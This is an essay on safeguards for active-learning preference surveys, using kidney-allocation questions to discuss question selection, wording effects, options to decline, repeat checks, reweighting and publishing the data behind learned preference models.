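A simple rule would limit close calls to at most half of a session's questions and fill the rest with clear cases. Close calls could be defined, for example, as pairs where the learner's estimated probability for either answer is between 30% and 70%. This mix should limit the changes in judgment that appeared in the laboratory when clear examples became rare, and should also give tired respondents some relief.

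Limiting uncertain questions to half of a session makes the session moderately longer. A question at 50% has an information value of 0.25 and one at 90% has 0.09, so a session split evenly between them averages 0.17. The learner would need about one and a half times as many questions as it would if all of them were at 50%. If the clear cases were at 99%, it would need nearly twice as many. Nobody seems to have tested such a cap with people, and one half is only a reasonable starting point.

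Varying the starting point addresses anchoring. The program can draw each respondent's first few questions, or its own initial guess about the weights, at random from a sensible range. This takes almost no extra work in a survey of many people. To study one person, a researcher can run two sessions on different days, one starting from a high value of a dependent and one from a low value. That doubles the work, and a change of mind between the days could be mistaken for an effect of the starting point.

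Varying the starting point has better evidence than most safeguards, because the health and environmental studies randomized first offers and found large effects. It reveals anchoring but does not remove it. If every start in a time trade-off lies between 0 and 10 years, anchoring still draws the average answer towards 5, and the designer chooses that range.

### Letting people decline to choose

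A respondent with no preference between two patients should be able to say so. The strongest evidence comes from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also answer that they would flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%). That is far more often than labellers chose "don't know" in the experiment described earlier, perhaps because the kidney questions are moral ones.

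When forced to choose, people gave 83% of their answers to the more popular patient in each pair. Among people who could decline to choose, 89% of the definite answers went to that patient. Counting each coin flip (an undecided answer) as half a vote for each patient lowers this to 77%. Neither excluding the undecided answers nor splitting them evenly reproduces the forced-choice result. To reach 83%, about 71% of the undecided answers would have to go to the more popular patient, assuming the option to decline changed nothing else. Many undecided people probably leaned toward one patient, but not strongly enough to choose.

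Forced answers can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, two patients are identical except that A has three alcoholic drinks a week and B has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked A, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. If 90% of forced answers favour A, the standard formula with β = 1 puts the value of one fewer drink at 2.2, more than that of seven elderly dependents in the earlier example. But the respondents may have been using the only difference on the screen as a tiebreaker.

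People decline for different reasons. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once, and no single explanation fitted most of them. The best explanation for 29 people was that the patients seemed about equally deserving, and for 22 it was that both patients had strong claims.

A bare "cannot say" button therefore collects too little. The program should follow it with a short choice of reasons:

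- "They are too alike" is evidence of a near-tie.
- "I would leave it to chance" may express a view about fairness, and a policy could adopt it by drawing lots.
- "It depends on …" lets the respondent name a missing fact, which the program can add before asking again.

The learner should keep these answers and model them separately, because they show where a person would not want a machine to decide alone.

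The main argument against allowing "I don't know", as in political surveys, is that people may use it to avoid thinking. A program can detect some of this avoidance. Angluin and colleagues describe a model by Frazier and others (1994) in which respondents are not allowed to answer "I don't know" if their other answers already imply the answer. Suppose a respondent prefers a patient with two dependents to another patient, but cannot choose between them when the first has three. The program can point this out and ask again, although the respondent may have a reason that the model doesn't include.

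Each declined question also leaves the learner with less information, so sessions get longer. Forcing an answer would still be hard to defend, because the learner would then treat it as a considered preference.

Designers should pilot the option to decline with people, because language models are poor substitutes for them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models rarely declined to choose between patients, whether they could do so by flipping a coin or by saying that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, or that the two were too similar.

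### Fixed examples, shuffling and background

Even when most questions are close calls, the program can remind respondents of the whole range of cases. It could show the same two patients at the top of every screen, one with a very strong claim and one with a very weak claim, or bring such patients back every ten questions. The laboratory evidence for this safeguard comes from judgments of single items, so its benefit for comparisons between patients is inferred.

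Examples can also distort answers. Eckman and colleagues report that people tend to leave out uncommon items when a survey question lists only common examples. Labellers also rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions. Showing every respondent the same example patient with four elderly dependents might lead respondents to think that dependents are what matters. The examples should therefore differ on several features and come from the range of patients the hospital actually sees, and different respondents should see different examples.

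Randomizing which patient appears on the left has no downside and guards against people who favour one side or click the same position throughout. Randomizing the order of the features on the screen has little downside, though respondents may need slightly longer to find their place.

The order of the questions is harder to randomize, because an active learner uses each answer to pick the next question. One compromise is to select ten questions at a time and shuffle them with some clear cases. This is less efficient, because the learner picks the tenth question without the answers to the other nine. Another compromise is to choose at random among the 20 highest-scoring questions. Neither method removes order effects from an individual's answers, and nobody seems to have tested either for this purpose.

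Unusual cases often need an explanation. For the patient who would gain no years of life but work 50 hours a week, the question could include a sentence explaining that the transplant would free the patient from dialysis without prolonging life. This explanation belongs in the question itself because, according to Eckman and colleagues, people often skip instructions and rarely open links to definitions.

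Added background takes time to read and can distract from other features, as seems to have happened in the income survey with twelve features. It can also introduce a framing effect, since "free from dialysis" sounds better than "no longer than without surgery". A clinician should therefore check the wording, and a pilot should compare two neutral versions. If nobody can supply a believable explanation, the learner should probably drop the case.

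### Saying why the program asks

Respondents may take an odd question as a hint about what matters. A short statement that takes a few seconds to read could discourage this: "A program chose these patients because it cannot yet predict your answer. The numbers do not show what is typical or important."

The closest test with people gives only partial support. When the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* told people which feature to concentrate on, they reported a lower workload, but one participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. The statement above explains how the program chose the question but doesn't direct attention to dependents or anything else, and nobody has tested whether such an explanation is enough.

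Knowing the purpose can also change the answers. Studies by Treiman and others, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that people often adjust their judgments when they believe a system will learn from them. Some override their own view to teach the system a norm they want it to follow. That would distort answers meant for a film recommender, but it might bring answers about a hospital policy closer to what the person endorses.

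### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Most of these measures adapt the questions to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead change how people answer so that the answers better fit the learner's response model.

Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Everyone first learned the scoring, which was −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. Even with the scores fixed, people can judge a path in different ways. One model assumes they add up the points along the path. Another, called regret, assumes they look at how far each move fell short of the best one available. The paper illustrates the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way.

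The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other:

- They displayed each path's points or regret next to it, without telling people to use the figure. Compared with 42 people who saw no figures, the 39 who saw points and the 43 who saw regret gave answers that fitted the matching model significantly better.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. Both groups shifted as intended. When other participants had the same training and then moved to a different game, only the training in points still worked. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret had worn people out.
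- They changed only the question, with nine people in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards the points model, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

The effects of wording were hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third way of judging, but the answers moved significantly towards regret instead.

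Better-fitting answers usually produced better agents, but training people to add up points led to worse results than no training when the learner used the points model. The researchers left out every "can't tell" answer, so the fit describes only the pairs on which people were willing to choose.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying rewards. That claim is easy to accept in their experiment because the researchers supplied the rewards. A kidney survey has no rewards fixed in advance. If people partly form their preferences while answering, teaching them how to answer may also help form those preferences.

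An instruction helps when it settles what the question means and leaves respondents free to hold any view. "Who should receive the kidney?" and "Who would benefit most from it?" are different questions, so telling respondents which one they are answering removes an ambiguity. Telling them whether to judge a doctor's decision or its outcome does too.

Guidance distorts people's judgments when it tells them how to weigh the considerations. Suppose a designer teaches respondents to give each patient points for every feature and add them up, because the learner's model is linear. Someone who thinks that dependents matter more for young patients can no longer express that. Their answers will fit the model better, and the evidence that the model was wrong will disappear. Showing respondents the learner's estimate of each patient's score would be worse, since they might simply follow it.

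Designers can test an instruction to respondents by asking whether people with opposite views could both follow it and still give opposite answers. They can also check whether respondents accept the resulting choices once the instruction is removed. A better fit between the model and the answers is not enough to justify an instruction, because telling respondents to always pick the patient on the left would produce an excellent fit.

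### Rare cases with high stakes

The strongest objection to avoiding strange cases is that they may be the ones where a system most needs guidance. Suppose one case in 1,000 is an emergency in which a mistake does 500 times as much harm as in an ordinary case. If the system errs equally often in both, the emergencies account for about a third of the total harm. A random sample of 60 cases would have only a 6% chance of including any.

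Leaving such cases out can be dangerous. In the navigation task described earlier, only the learner that invented positions discovered the trap. *Asking Smarter Questions* cites work by Tian and others (2026) on a similar problem, in which reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour overrate behaviour that people reject.

The objection holds for rare cases but not for impossible ones, because nobody needs guidance on a patient who cannot exist. For cases that can occur, the penalty should depend on the stakes as well as the frequency. A designer can weight the information in each query by the harm that a mistake would do, or reserve perhaps 10 of 60 questions for rare emergencies that clinicians consider realistic.

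Asking a question doesn't guarantee a useful answer, and a distorted answer may leave the learner confident in a wrong conclusion. Without an answer, the learner remains uncertain and can refer the case to a person. Referral is therefore a reasonable alternative to asking when someone is available to decide in time, but otherwise it only postpones the problem.

Researchers can take more care with a small set of rare cases than an adaptive session allows. Fuller descriptions help most here, since ten long cases are less tiring than 60. Researchers can also give respondents more time. Eckman and colleagues report that warning people who answered too fast slowed them down without making them quit. However, more thought does not remove every distortion, since asking philosophers to reflect did not reduce the effect of order on their judgments.

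Putting each case to several people averages out individual mistakes and shows where people disagree. It doesn't remove a shift that affects all of them, such as one caused by the wording. Pooling answers is also hard to combine with active selection. When Zhou and Biyik trained their learners on labels from a crowd, none of the active versions beat its random counterpart, perhaps because the labels mixed several people's preferences. A learner should therefore fit each respondent separately before combining the results.

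People can also state general principles, which may cover emergencies that no question describes. In the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people first said which features of a patient should and should not count. A program then took two features that the person had called relevant and built a pair of patients who differed only on those, with each patient favoured by a different feature. The person then had to apply their own principles to a case where those principles conflicted.

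Another approach is to ask people for limits on what they would accept. In a user study in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), people reached better results by setting these limits with sliders than with pairwise choices alone. The researchers suspect that setting exact numbers takes more mental effort than picking one of two options. A hospital could use such a limit to rule out any transplant with less than a certain chance of success, however strong the patient's other claims.

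The order in which philosophers saw moral dilemmas changed which principles they endorsed, so principles are not a neutral standard for judging the cases. People who have just stated a principle may also feel bound to follow it. Half of the respondents should therefore see the principles first, and the other half should see the cases first. If a person's principle conflicts with their judgment of an emergency, the program should show them both and let them revise either.

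## Safeguards in checking and correcting the answers

Even well-chosen questions can distort the answers, so a survey team also needs ways to notice distortion as the answers come in. It can withhold some answers from the learner, ask some questions twice and adjust the fitted model. Researchers have tested several of these measures in ordinary surveys, but rarely with people answering questions chosen by an active learner.

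### Random reference questions

The program draws some pairs at random from the hospital's records and mixes them with the selected ones. The learner does not use the answers about the random pairs to choose its next question or to fit the weights. After fitting the model to the answers about the selected pairs, the team uses it to predict the answers about the random pairs.

The model also gives each of those predictions a probability, and the average of these probabilities is the accuracy to expect if the model is right. Suppose the expected accuracy on 60 random questions is 82%, but only 68% of the predictions are correct. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 10 points with that many questions, so a gap of 14 points is a warning.

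Accuracy alone can hide serious errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human preferences after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but swapping 16% for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. The team should therefore also check the model's probabilities. When the model gives a patient an 80% chance of being chosen, people should choose that patient about 80% of the time.

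A gap doesn't show that the answers are distorted, because the model may have the wrong form, as it did for the respondent who valued only the first five years of waiting. The team should refit the selected answers with a model that allows for curves and interactions. If the gap closes, the original model's form was probably the cause.

Another check is to fit the original model to 50 of the 60 random answers, predict the other ten, and repeat until each answer has been predicted once. With so few answers, this model should predict less accurately than one fitted to 280 selected answers. If it does better, the selected answers are a misleading guide to ordinary cases. If both models predict badly, the respondent may be very inconsistent or the model may be wrong for both kinds of question.

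Some random questions should come before the first selected one, because a long run of close calls could also change the answers to later random questions, and the model would then predict those answers accurately. If the model predicts later random answers much better than the early ones, the respondent's judgments have probably changed, though either practice or the selection of questions could have caused the change.

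### Exact repeats

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published surveys in which people chose between two profiles, such as political candidates. After five comparisons, respondents saw the first one again with the profiles swapped left and right. They made the same choice 77% of the time on average. None of the 9,472 people in the full set of surveys reported noticing a repeated question, so a program can probably hide repeats well.

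Clayton and colleagues convert agreement into an error rate. If people report the wrong choice with probability τ, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Agreement of 77% implies an error rate, τ, of about 13%. Such errors reduce a feature's measured effect to 1 − 2τ, or about 0.73, of its true size, so a measured effect of 10 points becomes 13.6 points after correction.

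The correction assumes that the error rate is unrelated to what people prefer. In realistic surveys, agreement hardly depended on how complex or how similar the profiles were. The assumption is harder to defend for an active learner's questions, because respondents choosing between kidney patients were much less stable on controversial pairs than on obvious ones. It is safer to compare repeated answers with the model's forecast. If the model gives one patient a 60% chance of being chosen, two answers to the same question should differ 48% of the time, and only disagreement beyond that is a warning.

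Repeating questions can also reveal drift within a session. Suppose a respondent changes ten answers. If the changes were noise, about five would move towards the patient with more dependents. If nine do, something has probably changed how the respondent weighs dependents. Repeating questions can't reveal a distortion that is present both times a question is asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of the questions, with at least 20 other questions before each repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate for a person whose true agreement is 80% could easily be off by 18 points.

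They also suggest excluding unstable answers or giving them less weight, but say it is unknown whether this improves reward models. This could harm an active learner, because it would mostly remove or down-weight the close comparisons the learner relies on. A team should give answers less weight only when they are less stable than the model predicts.

### Reworded repeats

A reworded repeat describes the same two patients in different words. For example, "has three elderly dependents" might become "supports three elderly relatives". "Looks after both parents and an aunt" would add facts, so a different answer could be reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues give a similar example, in which asking whether a response is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a criterion.

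Repeating some questions word for word gives a baseline for how often people contradict themselves. If they do so on 20% of exact repeats and 35% of comparable reworded questions, the wording accounts for about 15 points. Twenty reworded questions from one person are too few to establish such a difference, so the team has to pool answers from many respondents. Half the respondents should see one wording first and half the other, or the team could mistake a change over time for an effect of the wording.

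The direction of the changes also matters. A new phrase that moves answers equally in both directions may only make the question harder to read, while one that moves them mostly toward patients with dependents has shifted the judgment. Neither result shows which wording is neutral.

### The direct test of selection

The studies of learning machines lack an experiment that randomly assigns people to answer either a series of machine-selected questions or an equally long series of randomly selected ones, then asks everyone the same target questions. A team could run this experiment if it wrote the target questions beforehand and left them out of both series.

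Suppose a target question sets one dependent against three years of waiting. After the random run, 50% of people choose the patient with the dependent, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 60% after the active run. The number of answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, n is about 385 per group, or 770 people in all if each gives one answer. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 1,560 per group, and some of the order effects in national surveys were that small.

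Asking each person ten target questions reduces the number of people needed, but not tenfold, because someone who favours dependents once will tend to do so again. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, ten answers give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, so each group needs about 108 people.

The test should therefore be run for a whole project, because a single respondent can't give 770 independent answers or do the random run unaffected by the active run. A developer could test each selection rule once and repeat the test when the rule, the wording or the population changes.

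If the learner starts by overvaluing dependents for some people and undervaluing them for others, its early questions may shift the two groups' judgments in opposite directions, and these shifts could cancel out in the average. To check for this, the team can randomly assign a high or low starting guess to each person in the active group. Another group could answer questions that the learner had selected for somebody else, which would separate the effect of an unusual mix of cases from the effect of tailoring questions to the person.

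A difference between the groups would show that the earlier questions had changed people's judgments, but not which group answered more faithfully. The random run may also have influenced people, and a group that answered only the target questions would help to show how much.

### Corrections in the model

Some distortions leave a pattern that the model can estimate and remove. A preference for the patient on the left is the easiest to correct. Clayton and colleagues point out that analysts can code the side as one more feature of the pair. If people choose the left-hand patient in 60% of pairs that would otherwise be even, the term for the side is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which equals four years of waiting in the earlier example. The estimate is trustworthy because the program assigns the sides at random.

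Terms for order and for the preceding case are harder to estimate. The model could let the weight on dependents change over the session, or add a term for how good a trade the previous pair offered. But in an active session, each question depends on earlier answers and later questions tend to be closer calls, so the model may not be able to separate the effects of fatigue from those of closeness. Spreading random reference questions through the session helps because their content doesn't depend on earlier answers.

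The team can also give odd cases their own noise level. Suppose the weights from ordinary questions imply a utility difference of 1.5 between two odd patients. With β = 1, people should choose the better one 82% of the time and give the same answer on about 70% of repeats. If they give the same answer on only 60%, the implied probability of choosing the better one is 72% and β is about 0.64. The learner will then draw weaker conclusions from odd cases. This protects against extra noise but does not remove a systematic shift in the answers.

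Reweighting corrects for an unrepresentative mix of cases. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, developed weights for learners that draw from a pool. In its simplest form, the weight of an answer is the case's real-world frequency divided by its probability of being selected by the program. This requires that every case in the pool have some chance of selection and that the program record that chance. A rule that always picks the top-scoring pair doesn't meet the first requirement, but a designer can fix this by having the program pick at random for, say, one question in ten.

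Reweighting lowers precision when the selected cases differ greatly from real ones. Suppose ordinary patients make up 95% of the hospital's cases but only 10% of 280 selected questions. The 28 answers about ordinary patients get a weight of 9.5 each, and the other 252 get about 0.06. If all the answers are equally noisy, the weighted average is only about as precise as one from 31 random questions. The 60 reference questions alone would give a more precise average. But Farquhar and colleagues found that with a well-designed selection rule, reweighting could both remove the bias and increase precision.

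In experiments, reweighting improved linear models but slightly worsened some neural networks, because the bias from active selection had partly offset the networks' tendency to overfit. Reweighting is therefore more likely to help with a short list of weights on patients' features than with a large reward model, although none of the experiments involved preferences. If the response model is correct, the likelihood argument makes reweighting unnecessary, so it is mainly useful for protecting against a wrong model. It also can't make use of synthesized queries about patients who never occur, because their weight would be zero.

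### A shift present in every question

Suppose a respondent would, on reflection, value each dependent at 0.3, but the phrase "elderly dependents" adds another 0.2 whenever it appears. If it appears in every question, the answers depend only on the sum:

measured weight = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

A weight of 0.5 with no shift would give every answer the same probability as a weight of 0.1 with a shift of 0.4. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of their sum more precise but can't separate the weight from the shift. Testing the model on the random reference questions won't reveal the shift, because those questions contain the phrase too and the model will predict them well. Exact repeats won't reveal it either, because the answers will look stable. Reweighting can't remove the shift, because it only changes how much each answer counts and the shift is in all of them.

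A correction can only address influences that differ between versions of a question. Swapping sides reveals a preference for one side, and a second wording reveals the difference between two wordings. Neither can reveal an influence that every version shares, such as knowing that no real patient is involved. The direct test has the same limit, since comparing two groups cannot reveal anything that shifts both equally. Detecting such an influence takes evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as a real decision.

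### Showing people what their answers imply

Respondents may recognize a mistake when they see what their answers imply. A program could display the message "Your answers suggest that you would give the kidney to a patient with one dependent over a patient who has waited three years longer." The respondent could then accept this conclusion, reject it or revise the answers that produced it.

Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner (2017), in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, showed 100 people in Germany the ranking of health states implied by their time trade-off answers. Participants could flag answers they thought needed reconsidering but could not change them. Removing the flagged answers reduced inconsistencies. This shows that people recognized some contradictions, but not that the remaining answers were closer to what they wanted.

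Economists have studied revision more closely, using rules of rational choice such as transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then showed them where their choices between gambles had broken those rules. People changed their choices in 47% of the conflicts, gave up the rule in 13%, and left more than a third unresolved.

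Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that revised decisions better reflect what people want, because people have more information when they revise. A seminar abstract from the University of Michigan describes a study of 601 students that makes the same assumption about hypothetical retirement investments. These students also revised towards consistency on average.

Later experiments weaken the case for treating inconsistency as error. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the gambling data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found evidence that people saw violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used more neutral language and let people revise all their choices, including those that involved no conflict. Of the violations they could clearly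 classify, about 70% were deliberate and 30% were mistakes. Some people may have broken a rule to avoid regretting a gamble afterwards, and could reasonably stand by that choice.

Respondents can also become more consistent without anyone explaining the conflicts in their answers. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that fewer people violated each of six rules in the last of five rounds of choices than in the first. Someone choosing who should receive a kidney would become more consistent if they started picking whoever had waited longest. Greater consistency after revision is therefore weak evidence that the answers are better.

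People may also approve conclusions that are not theirs. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked for their reasons. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted only the response they had rejected. Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents who see an earlier answer tend to say it still applies.

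Asking "Is this right?" is therefore a poor check. The program could instead show two summaries, one from the respondent's answers and one from somebody else's, and ask which fits the respondent better. If people pick their own only about half the time, their approval of a summary is weak evidence that it is accurate. When answers conflict, the wording should make it as easy to leave the conflict as to remove it, and the team should store both the original and the revised answers.

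The team could find out whether revision helps by adding it to the direct test. If people who saw active questions and people who saw random ones gave different answers at first but similar answers after revising, the revised answers would depend less on the questions that led to them. A follow-up some weeks later could check whether people still endorsed their revised answers. Nobody seems to have tried either step with an active learner.

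### A budget of 400 questions

At ten seconds a question, 400 kidney queries take a little over an hour. The plan below splits them into five sessions of 80.

| Type of question | Total | Per session | How the program chooses and places them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 280 | 56 | By the selection rule, with every pair in the pool keeping some chance |
| Random reference | 60 | 12 | From hospital records, with three before the session's first selected question |
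| Exact repeats | 40 | 8 | Half from selected and half from random questions, with sides swapped and at least 20 questions in between |
| Reworded repeats | 20 | 4 | Same patients in new words, with the same spacing |

The checks take up 30% of the budget, but once they are complete, the team can add the answers from them to the final fit.

One person's results are too imprecise for fine thresholds, so the team should first pool results from a pilot of 20 people. That gives 1,200 random questions, 800 exact repeats and 400 reworded ones. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, chance could still produce a gap of about 4 points on the random questions. The thresholds below are reasonable but untested starting points, and the team should set its own before it sees any answers.

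| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions is at least 5 points below the model's forecast, and a richer model does not close the gap | Change the selection rule, with a larger penalty on odd cases and fewer close calls, and repeat the pilot |
| People contradict themselves on exact repeats at least 5 points more often than the model predicts | Find out which cases are responsible, then raise their noise level or drop them |
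| New wording moves answers at least 10 points in one direction | Stop until the team has settled on a wording it can defend |
| Models fitted to 50 random answers predict better than models fitted to 280 selected ones | Stop active selection and use random questions |
| A separate direct test finds a shift of 10 points or more | Stop active selection until a revised rule passes the test |

For an individual, only extreme results justify action. Someone who contradicts themselves on half of the obvious pairs is probably not reading them, so the program should end the session rather than look for a better question.

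The published data should include each question's exact wording, its place in the order, the side each patient appeared on, and the program's chance of selecting it. Without those chances, nobody else can reweight the answers. The team should also release the selection code, the records or frequencies behind the random questions, every declined or revised answer, and the results of all checks, including those that found nothing. Response times can help identify careless answers, but Eckman and colleagues warn that collecting such data raises privacy concerns.

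These details matter because other people may use the answers for purposes the learner was not built for. Farquhar and colleagues cite work showing that actively collected datasets become tied to the algorithm that selected them, and often remain in use longer than it does. Outsiders can also find errors that the original team missed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only when they inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.
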